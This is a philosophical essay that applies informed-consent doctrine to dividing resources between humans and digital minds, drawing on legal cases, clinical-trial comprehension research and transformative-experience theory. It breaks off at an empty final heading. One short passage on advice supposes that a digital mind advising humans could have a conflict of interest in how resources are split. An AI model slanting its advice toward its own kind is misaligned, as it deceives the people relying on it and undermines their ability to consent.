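# Informed consent to transitions that humans cannot fully understand

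## What informed consent requires and what is being decided

The allocation decision is the choice of how to divide resources between existing humans and digital minds after the arrival of advanced AI. A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and whose interests may matter morally. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that such minds could turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than people can. Software copies quickly and exactly, so digital minds could come to outnumber humans within a fraction of a human lifetime. They would need no housing and no protection from disease or ageing. They could also run fast. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, and a digital mind with enough hardware might live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Designers could also leave out the boredom and tolerance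 that wear down human pleasures. Shulman and Bostrom use the term super-beneficiary for a being that gets far more well-being from a given amount of resources than a human does. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, objects that they run together two different things: one being that outdoes a human, and a population that does so by sheer numbers. (Either would put pressure on the human share, but a person asked to give something up might reasonably want to know which it was.)

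Existing humans' consent may matter because digital minds could have strong competing claims to resources. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a universal basic income. If digital minds have as strong a claim to it as humans do, and multiply quickly, an equal payment would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. If the money went wherever it did the most good, it would buy a digital mind a year of life before it bought a human a day. On a simple utilitarian view, which counts only total well-being, humans should hand over everything. Many theories of rights reject that conclusion and forbid taking people's possessions merely because someone else would benefit more. Shulman and Bostrom look for a compromise that leaves humans a small share of an enormously larger total. If people have rights over what they hold, the natural way to make such a division legitimate is to get their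 permission. The most developed account of when permission is valid comes from medicine.

### The elements of consent in one back operation

Informed consent is permission that is valid because a competent person gave it freely after learning what matters. Bioethicists usually divide it into elements, five of which are enough to follow a real case. The person must be able to understand and decide (competence). Whoever seeks the consent must supply the relevant information (disclosure), and the person must grasp it (understanding). Nobody may force or manipulate the choice (voluntariness). Finally, the person must permit the thing proposed (authorisation). Bioethics Today's *The Idea of a “Standard View” of Informed Consent* describes a standard view with two further elements, a recommendation from the professional and a decision by the patient.

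In February 1959 Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old clerk-typist at the FBI, had severe pain between his shoulder blades. His neurosurgeon, William Spence, suspected a ruptured disc and proposed a laminectomy, the removal of the rear arch of a vertebra. Spence knew that roughly one laminectomy in a hundred leads to paralysis. By Canterbury's account, Spence did not mention this risk, and when Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, he answered "not anymore than any other operation". The day after surgery Canterbury fell from his hospital bed while unattended, and within hours he could not move his legs. He still needed crutches when the case came to trial nine years later. These facts come from *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), in which the D.C. Circuit, a US federal appeals court, sent his lawsuit back for a new trial.

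Competence was complicated because Canterbury, at nineteen, was legally a minor. The judges saw no reason for Spence to have kept the risk from his mother, even if there had been a reason to keep it from him. On the family's evidence, Spence did not disclose the risk at all. Canterbury would probably have understood it, since a young man has some idea of what losing the use of his legs would mean, and the court thought that only an exceptional patient would fail to follow a plain explanation "at least in a rough way". Nobody threatened him. He asked no questions, but the court did not hold that against him, because patients may be too overawed or frightened to ask, or may not know what to ask about. His mother signed a form authorising the operation later that day, after it was over, and witnesses disagreed about whether she had agreed by telephone beforehand.

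Spence won in the end, according to Canterbury's obituary in the Valley News, but the 1972 ruling became a foundation of the doctrine.

### From "doctor knows best" to a duty to disclose

For most of the history of medicine, Spence's silence would have counted as good practice. He argued at trial that mentioning paralysis might frighten patients away from surgery they needed. The Hippocratic writings of ancient Greece also advise physicians to reveal nothing about a patient's present or future condition, because many patients had become worse after hearing about it.

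Research on human subjects had an explicit consent rule before ordinary treatment did. *The Nuremberg Code* (1947) came out of the trials of Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners. Its first principle makes voluntary consent "absolutely essential" and requires that the subject have "sufficient knowledge and comprehension" to reach an enlightened decision. Each person who starts or directs the experiment must check the quality of the consent and may not delegate that duty. The subject may stop the experiment on reaching a state in which continuing seems impossible. According to *Informed Consent*, Encyclopedia.com's history of the doctrine, a commitment to informed consent in ordinary treatment had no firm basis before the late 1950s, and discussion then moved gradually from what doctors must disclose towards what patients understand.

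Courts had to turn this into a test of which risks a doctor must mention. Under the oldest test, a doctor only has to disclose what other doctors customarily disclose. The D.C. Circuit rejected that test in Canterbury's case because it doubted that any real custom existed and objected to giving doctors a decision that belongs to the patient. Under the court's own test, a doctor must disclose every material risk, meaning one that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant in deciding whether to go ahead. The doctor must also describe the alternatives and what is likely to happen without treatment. The judges considered requiring doctors to disclose whatever the individual patient would have found significant, but declined because a doctor could hardly know that.

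The UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) went further. Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes who was expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers face a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the mother's pelvis. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk, because the chance of grave injury to the baby was very small and because, she said in evidence, most women who heard of the risk would ask for a caesarean section. The baby's shoulders got stuck, he lost oxygen during the twelve minutes it took to free him, and he has cerebral palsy. The Scottish courts had asked whether a responsible body of medical opinion would accept the obstetrician's silence, and on that test they found for the health board. The Supreme Court abandoned the test for the disclosure of risks and found for Montgomery.

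Under the test that replaced it, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows, or ought to know, that this particular patient would. The judges took the second part from an Australian case about an operation that carried a risk of blindness in one eye. The patient was already blind in the other, so the risk mattered far more to her than to most people. They added that percentages alone cannot determine whether a risk is material, because that also depends on what the patient hopes to gain and how the harm would affect her life. A doctor may still withhold information that would seriously damage the patient's health, and may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency, but may not stay silent merely to prevent a choice the doctor thinks unwise.

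The two courts put different weight on understanding. The D.C. Circuit held that a doctor who makes a reasonable effort to explain has done his duty even if the patient does not fully understand. The UK Supreme Court said the conversation should aim for the patient to understand, and a doctor who bombards her with technical detail and collects a signature has not met the duty. How much a person must understand is still disputed, most visibly over clinical trials.

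Neither test was designed for risks that nobody knows. The American judges remarked that a doctor obviously cannot disclose a danger he is unaware of, though he may be at fault for not knowing. Some philosophers accept that consent can still be informed when the science is too young to have found the side effects. That seems right for a new drug, where what is unknown is usually small compared with what is known, but it is much harder to accept for the allocation decision, where nearly everything might be unknown.

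### Why consent matters, and what survives without understanding

Doctors know more medicine than patients do, so a patient's right to veto treatment needs a justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* lists seven, four of which apply most directly to a division of resources.

One reason to require consent is to protect patients from harm. Patients care about their own good more than their doctors do and know more about their own non-medical interests, so a veto guards them against careless doctors and overzealous researchers. But patients are sometimes wrong about what is good for them. The encyclopedia entry suggests that algorithms might one day reliably predict that a patient would have been glad of a treatment she refuses. If protection were the only reason to require consent, it is hard to see why her refusal should then stand.

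In the 1970s, autonomy became the leading justification for informed consent. A person is autonomous when she governs her own life by a plan she has chosen. Autonomy explains why doctors may not force a blood transfusion on a competent Jehovah's Witness who would die without it. It explains less well the case of a man who refuses a safe and urgent operation because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact. His decision is uninformed and so not fully autonomous, yet in medical practice doctors still may not operate on him by force.

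Control over one's body and property easily explains that man's case. The body is his, so others need his permission to touch it, whatever his reasons. But this justification cannot explain why the doctor has to inform him of anything, since property rights seldom bring a duty to make sure the owner understands. Trust, the last of the four, gives doctors a reason to be candid, because people who expect deceit or force will stay away from hospitals and medical research. However, a violation that nobody could ever discover would not reduce trust, and most people would still think it wrong.

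In an ordinary operation, these justifications all support the same conduct, so philosophers' disagreement about which one is fundamental makes no difference to patients. If Spence had mentioned the one per cent risk, Canterbury could have protected his own interests and used his own judgment. He would also have had meaningful control over his body and some reason to trust his surgeon.

Suppose a surgeon offers a procedure whose results nobody can explain to the patient in terms she can grasp. Her power to refuse protects her hardly better than a coin toss would, because she cannot tell a harmful offer from a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem in research on anonymised health records. The main danger there is a breach of data security, which few patients can assess, so asking each of them for consent may protect nobody, and the useful safeguards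 are technical, legal and democratic. The surgeon's patient still has control, since she can say yes or no to what happens to her body. Trust can survive too, if the surgeon is frank about how little anyone can tell her. Philosophers disagree about autonomy. Some hold that she cannot autonomously authorise a procedure she does not understand. Others think a fair opportunity to decide is enough, and others think her consent is valid if she knows how poor her understanding is and still prefers to go ahead.

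Whether consent without understanding is valid depends on why consent is required. The lack of understanding is a minor problem for someone who cares mainly about ownership, but someone who cares about protection should put less effort into consent and more into safeguards that work whether or not the person understands.

A refusal of an intervention in one's body usually binds others even when it rests on a mistake, so refusals are less vulnerable to misunderstanding than permissions. This rule is hard to extend to the allocation decision. In medicine it has an exception for severe danger to third parties, and digital minds that already exist and would go without resources might count as such third parties. It may also be impossible to simply decline. In *Montgomery*, Lady Hale observed that a pregnant woman cannot choose to leave the baby inside her, so she must choose between two ways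 of giving birth, each with its own risks. Similarly, refusing to divide resources leaves them with whoever already holds them.

### Transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul defines terms for choices whose results a person cannot grasp beforehand. An experience is epistemically transformative if a person cannot know what it is like before having it. For example, no description can tell someone who has never eaten durian how it will taste. An experience is personally transformative if it changes what the person values. A transformative experience is both. The standard example is becoming a parent. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of her book on the subject, Paul (2014) imagines another, in which friends who have already become vampires say they love it but cannot explain it to a human. Some philosophers object that a good imagination, or experience of something similar,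 can tell a person a fair amount in advance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul answers that an experience may then not be transformative for that person, though it is for others. The objection is weakest for experiences unlike anything in the person's past, such as gaining a new sense. Paul also questions whether anyone can choose transformative experiences rationally, but her definitions do not depend on that argument.

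### Where the allocation decision strains the doctrine

The most obvious difficulty is limited understanding. Canterbury could have pictured life on crutches, but a person asked to accept a share of a world populated mostly by digital minds would have to picture a society with no precedent. Shulman and Bostrom write that those minds may differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. Some of the difficulty is ignorance that research might reduce. But some of the change may be epistemically transformative in Paul's sense, in which case better explanations would help only to a limited extent.

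Changing values would be a separate problem even if the explanation were perfect. The second limb of the *Montgomery* test requires a doctor to consider what the particular patient cares about, which works because patients care about much the same things after an operation as they did when they agreed to it. If living alongside digital minds changed what people valued, those who lived with the result would hold different values from those who consented, and it is not clear which values the person seeking consent should consider.

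A division of the world's resources binds even those who voted against it, whereas a patient can refuse her own operation without stopping anyone else's. Public policy already binds people without their individual consent. Governments change traffic rules, which affect how many people die on the roads, without asking each citizen, and hardly anyone thinks they should. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also holds that full informed consent is most needed when an intervention is risky, far-reaching and contested, and the allocation decision is all three. A majority vote might therefore not be enough, but unanimity cannot realistically be achieved.

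The remaining difficulty is finding reliable advice. The D.C. Circuit called the patient's dependence on the doctor for information "well-nigh abject", even though Canterbury could have asked a second neurosurgeon. People facing the allocation decision may depend on AI systems whose reasoning no human can check, and a second system might share the first one's errors. Shulman and Bostrom expect that some digital minds could work as advisers. A digital mind that advises humans on how much to give to digital minds has the kind of conflict of interest that makes consent requirements stricter in medicine.

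## Clinical trials: consent without much understanding

Medicine has more evidence on limited understanding than on any other difficulty with consent, and much of it comes from clinical trials. People who join a trial hear an explanation and sign a form, and since about 1980 researchers have asked them afterwards what they understood. Many trials use chance to decide which treatment each participant gets (randomisation), and some give part of the group a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient. Both ideas have proved hard to explain to participants.

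### What participants understand after signing

*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies that questioned a total of 135 groups of participants or their parents. The groups ranged from 8 to 1,789 people.

| What participants understood | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3% |
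| They were taking part in research | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8% |
| The trial had risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4% |
| At least one risk, by name | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0% |
| Placebo | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6% |
| Randomisation | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7% |

About a quarter of participants did not realise they had joined a research study. Tam and colleagues found no significant improvement on any item over thirty years. They suggest that trials may have become harder to explain, but acknowledge that their analysis may have lacked the statistical power to detect an improvement.

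These percentages are rough. The underlying studies disagreed widely, and *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials* (Faisal, Wade and colleagues, 2026) found only three high-quality measuring tools in the 148 studies it reviewed. The most popular questionnaire was relatively weak. Better measurement might well show poorer understanding, because on several items participants did less well when they had to answer in their own words than when they could pick from a list. A separate review, Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's *The reality of informed consent* (2021), concluded that only a small minority of patients accurately understood every aspect of what they had agreed to.

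Recent attempts to explain trials by video have made little difference to comprehension. In *Acceptability and effectiveness of a study information video* (2025), young people invited to join a study had the same average comprehension score with the video as without it, and 14.7% did not understand why they were signing the consent form. *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* (2025) also reports no real difference between video and written consent. Participants in both groups got about 90% of the factual questions right, but only about 35% correctly answered the one question that required inference. One question is weak evidence, but someone facing the allocation decision would also have to work out consequences from facts she could recite, and that may be the harder part.

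Better forms and longer conversations seem to help, according to an earlier meta-analysis that Tam and colleagues cite. But ethics boards can review only the forms, as *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (2026) points out, so nobody routinely checks the conversations.

Confusion may also affect people who say no. In a trial comparing surgery with radiotherapy for prostate cancer, the patients who declined to join rated their own understanding lower than those who joined, according to *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not* (2025). (These are self-ratings, and people who feel confused may simply be more likely to decline.)

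### The therapeutic misconception

Some participants know every procedure in a trial but misunderstand its purpose. A doctor chooses the treatment that seems best for the patient, while a researcher follows a protocol designed to answer a scientific question, which may mean assigning treatments by chance or adding biopsies and scans that the patient does not medically need. Mistaking research for ordinary care is called the therapeutic misconception, and people who do so tend to overestimate the benefits of taking part and underestimate the risks.

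Tam and colleagues found that 62.4% of participants did not have the misconception, which they define more narrowly, as not realising that the treatment might fail. The misconception was more common in phase I trials, the early tests of a drug's safety and dose, where patients have least reason to expect a benefit. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, cite a survey of American cancer patients in trials. In that survey, 29% wrongly agreed that researchers had already proved the trial treatment to be the best for their cancer, and another 40% were unsure. Some 64% did not recognise that the trial carried risks beyond those of standard care.

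This mistake is more serious than forgetting a side effect, because it concerns whose interests the other party serves. A person asked to accept a division of resources could make the same mistake about whoever proposes it.

### Invalid consent or a lower standard

The main codes of research ethics expect participants to understand what researchers tell them. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, for example, lists 26 items that researchers must disclose in every study and requires them to ensure that participants have adequately understood the information. If consent is invalid without that understanding, researchers have been experimenting on large numbers of people without valid consent, which most ethicists consider a grave wrong. Otherwise, valid consent requires less understanding than the codes suggest.

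Millum and Bromwich note that hardly anyone has called for a halt to trials. That could be complacency, or it could mean that few people believe in the official standard when following it would require stopping them.

### The case for a demanding standard

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, distinguish two senses of informed consent. One is autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others. The other is consent that satisfies an institution's rules. Either can occur without the other. Faden and Beauchamp imagine a nineteen-year-old, Carol, who has thought for years about giving a kidney to her twin and does so after an accident, in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. Carol authorises the operation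 autonomously, but her consent has no legal effect. Many trial participants seem to do the reverse, giving legally effective signatures without autonomously authorising anything.

For Faden and Beauchamp, authorising a proposal means more than going along with it. The person takes on some responsibility for what follows and gives someone else the authority to act, and she must understand that she is doing both. They compare a patient who merely submits to a doctor's orders with a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal. Their account implies that much of the consent researchers now accept is defective, regardless of the paperwork.

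Millum and Bromwich object with two cases. A drug has risks A, B, C and D. In the first case, the researcher knows only about A and B, through no fault of her own. She discloses them, adds that there may be unknown risks, and the participant agrees. In the second case, she also knows about C but does not disclose it, and everything else is the same. The participant understands the same things in both cases, but his consent seems valid only when the researcher is honest, so his understanding cannot explain the difference.

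This seems to refute the view that a participant must understand every fact that would matter to him. It is less damaging to Faden and Beauchamp, who require only substantial understanding. They could say that a participant who knows about A, B and the possibility of unknown risks understands enough, and that the dishonest researcher invalidates his consent by controlling his decision. But this reply depends heavily on what counts as "substantial", because if half the risks can be unknown, it is not obvious why nearly all of them could not be.

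### Protection without comprehension

Gopal Sreenivasan thinks the demanding standard wrongly turns an aspiration into a minimum requirement. In *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?* (2007, first published in 2003), he argues that it also makes investigators wholly responsible for whether participants understand, and would force them to stop many ethical studies. His alternative relies on independent review. Suppose an ethics committee has found that a trial is good for the participant, even without counting the benefits to science or future patients. A competent adult receives a proper explanation of the trial, does not understand its risks and benefits, and volunteers. Sreenivasan considers her consent valid because the committee has already protected the interests that understanding would have let her protect herself.

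Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, replies that almost no trials fit this description. Even a comparison of two standard treatments usually involves extra blood draws, scans or lumbar punctures, which add risk without helping the patient. The few studies that add nothing, such as some quality improvement projects, do give patients care directed at their own good, so patients who believe this are not mistaken. Sreenivasan also cannot extend the argument to all low-risk research, because participants' interests would then no longer be fully protected and their ignorance would matter again.

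Bromwich is probably right that few trials qualify, but goes too far in saying that the misconception cannot arise in those that do. A participant might rightly believe that a trial is good for her and still wrongly believe that her doctor chose her treatment. The objection also does not refute Sreenivasan's principle that a person's failure to understand the risks is much less alarming when someone trustworthy has established that the proposal benefits her. Sreenivasan also suggests treating consent given without understanding like refusal given without understanding, which Bromwich rejects because respecting a mistaken refusal does not wrong anyone.

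### Consent as a waiver

Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, describe consent as a waiver. People already have duties not to cut, drug or deceive one another, and someone who consents sets particular duties aside for a particular person and purpose. A patient who agrees to have her appendix out waives her protection against being cut only for that operation. Manson and O'Neill argue that consent can never be fully specific or explicit, and that more specific consent is not always ethically better.

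How much the person must understand is less clear. Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, reads Manson and O'Neill as requiring a meeting of minds about an action's nature, purpose, risks, benefits and alternatives. If so, their view rules out about as much existing consent as Faden and Beauchamp's. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also credits them with arguing that participants need not understand, or even hear about, any particular risk, because ready access to the information is enough to deter abuse and restore trust. Such access might be enough for a routine blood sample, but it offers little to a participant who doesn't know what to look up.

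Millum and Bromwich ask what a person must understand for her yes to count as consent to a particular act. If a patient mishears a request to draw blood as a question about traffic, his yes is not consent. They argue that he must understand that someone is asking for his consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he would be permitting. He need not understand the risks or the purpose, just as a person can lend a friend her car without knowing why the friend wants it.

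Researchers still have to disclose much more than this. On Millum and Bromwich's account, a researcher must disclose what she knows if she has reason to think it is relevant to the decision and judges that the participant would reasonably expect to hear it. She must also put it in terms she has reason to think he can follow. These requirements are meant to keep her from controlling his choice by controlling what he gets to consider. If she meets them, his consent can be valid even if he does not understand the risks.

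Millum and Bromwich consider the natural worry that this permits too much. In their example, Billy, who has epilepsy, agrees to an experimental brain implant after staring out of the window during the explanation. He knows that surgeons will open his skull and put something inside. Millum and Bromwich accept that his consent may be valid, but say it could still be wrong to enrol him, because researchers have a separate duty to help people decide well, and that duty grows with the stakes.

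That is a reasonable answer for Billy, but it is harder to accept for the quarter of participants who did not know they were in a study. Since a person does not have to understand the purpose, these participants' consent to each injection or scan might also be valid, and few ethicists would be comfortable saying so. The young people who did not know why they were signing the form may not have met even this low standard.

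### Knowing roughly how bad it could be

Dougherty thinks disclosure and understanding both matter, for different reasons. Someone who seeks consent has a duty to put the other person in a good position to decide, and cannot rely on consent that results from neglecting that duty. The duty covers only what the person seeking consent could reasonably be expected to know.

Dougherty adds that valid consent requires a minimum of understanding, regardless of what anyone is able to explain. In one example, mortar fire has trapped a refugee in a collapsed shelter. A medic can pull the refugee out now, with a 50% risk of paralysis, or wait for engineers who could do it safely, with a 10% risk that the shelter gives way first and kills the refugee. The medic could also prop up the shelter with a beam, but that would crush the refugee's foot. They share no language, and the medic can convey by gesture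 only the idea of moving the refugee, who gives a thumbs-up. The medic has hidden nothing and could not have explained more, but Dougherty does not think the thumbs-up is valid consent, because the refugee does not know about the risk of paralysis or the alternatives.

The refugee seems to meet Millum and Bromwich's conditions for valid consent. The refugee knows that the medic is asking, how to answer, and what the medic proposes to do. Millum and Bromwich could still say, as they do about Billy, that the medic has a duty of care not to act on the answer alone, so the two views may lead to the same rescue in practice. They differ over whether the refugee has waived a right, which would matter if the rescue went badly and the refugee complained of being wronged.

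Dougherty requires less understanding for valid consent than the textbook account does. A person who cannot grasp what a side effect would be like can still take responsibility for that ignorance, provided she knows that the risk exists, roughly how likely and how bad it is, and what the alternatives are. Whether a trial participant's consent is valid therefore depends on what she missed, and Dougherty does not think the trial data show that most consent is valid or that most is invalid. A participant who forgot a minor side effect has probably given valid consent, but one who did not know that the trial was riskier than standard care might not have.

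### Broad consent in biobanks

Biobanks store blood, tissue and health data for later research, and often nobody can say what that research will be. A donor in 2000 could not have agreed specifically to a technique invented in 2015. Many biobanks therefore ask for broad consent, which covers future studies of certain kinds under certain rules. Faden and Beauchamp's account allows this, since they say a person may authorise someone to act within general guidelines as well as to carry out one closely described procedure.

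Without the guidelines, broad consent would permit any later use. The 2018 version of the Common Rule, the main US regulation on human research, requires a description of future research detailed enough that a reasonable person would expect the studies researchers later do. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Taipei, which covers biobanks and health databases, requires that donors be told how the biobank is governed and who may have access. An independent ethics committee must approve later uses and check whether the original consent covers them. Donors may withdraw consent and ask for their identifiable samples and data back. They understand these rules and leave the committee to judge studies they will never hear about.

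Comprehension is a problem even under this arrangement. Millum and Bromwich describe a study by Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt, who asked a panel of experts to agree on what people must understand to give valid consent to biobank research. They then told the panel that a third of potential participants had not understood all of it, even after a review and a second test. For each of several items, more than 30% of the experts were unwilling to exclude people who had not understood it, in effect abandoning their own standard.

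Accepting broad consent may have been right because the stakes were low. A donor gives up very little and mainly risks her privacy, so even if she is wrong to consent, the decision is unlikely to be terrible by her own standards. Broad consent looks much less safe where the unknown consequences could be large.

### Knowing the terms but not the results

Suppose a proposal states what share of resources existing humans would keep, what digital minds could do with the rest, and who could change the arrangement later. A person might understand all of this and still have no idea what the resulting world would be like.

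Her consent would probably not meet Faden and Beauchamp's standard, since it is hard to see how she could substantially understand a choice whose main consequences are obscure to her. It might still be effective under whatever rules a government adopted, and officials could easily mistake meeting those rules for meeting the standard. Sreenivasan's argument would help her only if a reliable independent body had found that the division was good for her, without counting the benefits to digital minds. That condition is hard to meet when a proposal asks humans to give something up, and any reviewers might understand the results no better than she does.

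Her consent seems most defensible if consent is a waiver. She knows which claims she is giving up and to whom, which is enough on the more permissive reading of Manson and O'Neill. It is also enough for Millum and Bromwich, who don't treat ignorance that everyone shares as an obstacle, as long as those who propose the division have not withheld anything they know. But they would also say that stakes this high create a strong duty to help her decide well. It is unclear how anyone could fulfill that duty when nobody can predict the results.

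On Dougherty's view, someone could consent without being able to imagine the new world if she knew roughly how likely it was to go badly for her, how badly, and what would happen under the alternatives. If nobody can estimate even that, she is in much the same position as the refugee, whose yes is not enough. Dougherty thinks the medic must instead act in the refugee's best interests, though a thumbs-down might still have counted against moving them.

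The biobank rules suggest a partial solution in which people approve limits and an independent body judges each later step as its effects become clearer. This would work best if the early steps were small. Although a donor can usually ask for her sample back, humans may not be able to take resources back once digital minds depend on them to live.

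## Reconstructive surgery: consent when the patient's values may change

Better explanations could in principle clear up much of the confusion in clinical trials, but they might have made no difference to the surgical patients whom Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon (2023) describe in *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine*. Capitelli-McMahon works in plastic surgery, and the five cases are based on real patients, with details changed to protect privacy.

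### Two patients who had the facts

D, aged 55, had cancer of the tongue and the floor of the mouth. Surgeons proposed to remove the cancer and rebuild the area with skin and fat from D's forearm. They explained in depth how this would affect eating, drinking and speaking, and D was satisfied with their answers. D woke with a breathing tube in the neck and a feeding tube in the nose, and for a week could communicate only by whiteboard. After a month D could eat soft food and speak well enough to get by, but progress slowed. Six months after the operation D was very low, disappointed and resentful. D did not dispute that the surgeons had said what to expect, and struggled to put the unhappiness into words.

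E, aged 57, had burns over 65% of the body after a house fire. The risk of death was 84% on a standard score. Doctors gave emergency treatment without consent while E was unable to decide, and E later agreed to some early procedures. Then E began putting treatment off, saying they were not ready, and eventually refused even dressing changes, although staff warned this would probably be fatal. A psychologist, psychiatrists and an ethicist saw E. Nobody judged E suicidal, and E never expressed a wish to die. E regretted the refusals at a late stage, but died of infections in the untreated wounds.

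Neither case proves that anyone's values changed. D may have been depressed, or may have wanted the same things as before and found the result worse than it had sounded. E was in great pain. But it is hard to think of a further fact that would have helped either of them. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon contrast such patients with people who take an experimental cancer drug. In a drug trial, doctors can name the main dangers, such as a severe allergic reaction, without knowing how likely they are, and having those figures would largely solve the problem. D's surgeons instead lacked a way to help D think about becoming a different person.

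### Paul's argument

L. A. Paul's argument about transformative experience starts from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. A person lists the possible outcomes of each option. She gives each outcome a probability and a number for how much she would value it (its utility), multiplies the two, and adds up the results:

expected utility = sum of (probability × utility) over all outcomes

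She chooses rationally if no other option has a higher total. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) accepts that real people can only estimate these numbers, but thinks rough estimates are good enough.

Another of Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon's patients, A, aged 22, wanted surgery on a nose that had healed badly after a sports injury. Among people who rated their nose surgery on social media, 77% thought it had been worth it. If we assign A invented values of 10 for a good result, −5 for a disappointing one and 0 for no surgery, surgery has an expected value of 0.77 × 10 + 0.23 × (−5) = 6.55, so A should go ahead. A did have the surgery, and it succeeded, but six months later A regretted it and said that it "wasn't what I expected it to be like".

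A can get the 77% from other patients but has to supply the 10 alone. Paul thinks A cannot do this if the outcome is epistemically transformative. She borrows the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows every scientific fact about colour. When Mary walks out and sees something red, she still learns what red looks like. Before leaving, she cannot tell whether seeing red will delight or frighten her. Even if she knew she would feel joy, she would not know what it is like to feel joy while seeing red, so she cannot say how much the experience will be worth to her. Paul argues that someone deciding whether to have a first child is in the same position.

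A personally transformative outcome also changes the person's values, so she knows neither what the outcome will be like nor how she will judge it. Someone who now prizes sleep and independence might care much less about them as a parent, so even if she knew exactly how little she would sleep, she would not know how much she would mind. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon call such choices non-rational. An irrational person picks an option that scores lower than another, but here there are no scores to compare.

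In Crooked Timber's *What you can't expect when you're expecting* (2013), Paul and the sociologist Kieran Healy reject falling back on the cautious rule of avoiding the worst possible result. If having a child and bitterly regretting it is worse than anything that could come of staying childless, the rule requires everyone to stay childless, including Suzy, who believes she would love to have a baby.

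Paul's argument is much less convincing when one of the options is terrible. Without surgery, D would probably have had a painful, debilitating illness and then died. D did not need to know what life with a rebuilt mouth would feel like in order to prefer it to that. The argument works best for someone like A, who could have lived tolerably either way. Many critics also think that other people's reports can give a patient a rough idea of how good or bad each outcome would be, which Paul denies.

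### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own solution is that a person can choose rationally by valuing the discovery instead of the experience. Someone who has never skydived cannot say how much she would enjoy it, but she may know how much she enjoys trying new things. She has a good reason not to try it if she has hated every high-speed sport so far, but if she is adventurous, finding out what it is like may be worth the risk of a dull or unpleasant afternoon.

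Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon accept this for skydiving but not for experiences that also change a person's values. Such an experience can turn a cautious person into a keen risk-taker, or someone who values community into someone fiercely independent. The desire for discovery might also change, so the person who has to live with the result may not care that it was interesting to find out. Paul herself acknowledges that someone who prefers to discover what she will come to want must be prepared to give up what she wants now, including preferences she regards as part of her true self.

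They go too far if they mean that nobody can rationally choose to be changed. Some people emigrate or join religious orders partly to become someone else, and they seem to know what they are doing. But this justification is of little use in a hospital. D wanted to be rid of a cancer and had no reason to be curious about what sort of person the operation would produce.

### Weighing present and future selves

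In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew makes a more general proposal, which treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group who disagree. The person works out how much each self would value an outcome, then uses a weighted average of those values as the outcome's utility in the ordinary calculation.

Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon describe a patient, C, who lost a middle finger to a circular saw at age 50. Surgeons could try to reattach the finger, which meant complex surgery and months of physiotherapy, or close the stump, which was quicker but might leave C unable to hold small objects securely in a fist. C couldn't "be bothered" with rehabilitation, chose the stump, and three months later thought it was a good decision. But suppose living without the finger had made C care far more about grip. The example below uses invented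 numbers and leaves out past selves for simplicity.

| | Reattach the finger | Close the stump |
|---|---|---|
| Value to C now | 5 | 8 |
| Value to C afterwards | 7 | 3 |
| Average with 70% of the weight on C now | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| Average with equal weights | 6.0 | 5.5 |

C should choose the stump if C's present values get 70% of the weight, but should have the finger reattached if the weights are equal. The answer changes when present values get four-sevenths of the weight, or about 57%.

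The result also depends on how likely the change is. Suppose C's values have only a 50% chance of changing, and C will otherwise keep rating the options at 5 and 8. With equal weights, the stump again scores higher, at 6.75 compared with 5.5 for reattachment.

One objection is that C has no obvious way to pick the weights. A person might reasonably give more weight to selves who will live longer with the result, or to selves who resemble her more closely, and in this example those two rules could lead to different operations. If C may choose any weights, she can use the method to justify almost any decision.

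The method also assumes that C's present and future ratings are on the same scale. If C became more easily pleased after surgery, a 7 might stand for less than it does now, and nobody could check whether that had happened.

C also has to put numbers on values that C does not yet have. Pettigrew proposes listing the values a person might end up with and giving each a probability, based on what other people report (quoted in Black, Forsberg and Skelton, 2023, *Transformative Choice and Decision-Making Capacity*). That may be good enough for hand surgery, which many people have had.

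A more troubling objection is that the averaging ignores how the future values come about. A treatment that made patients content with whatever happened would score well whenever future selves had most of the weight, even if every patient would have been appalled by it beforehand. Pettigrew could answer that such patients should put more weight on the present, but they would need a reason to do so, and the averaging does not provide one.

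Even if the weighted average is the right guide for C, a surgeon may not use it to overrule C. A surgeon who thinks C is neglecting the future can say so, but may not attempt reattachment if C still refuses it.

### The doctor's dilemma

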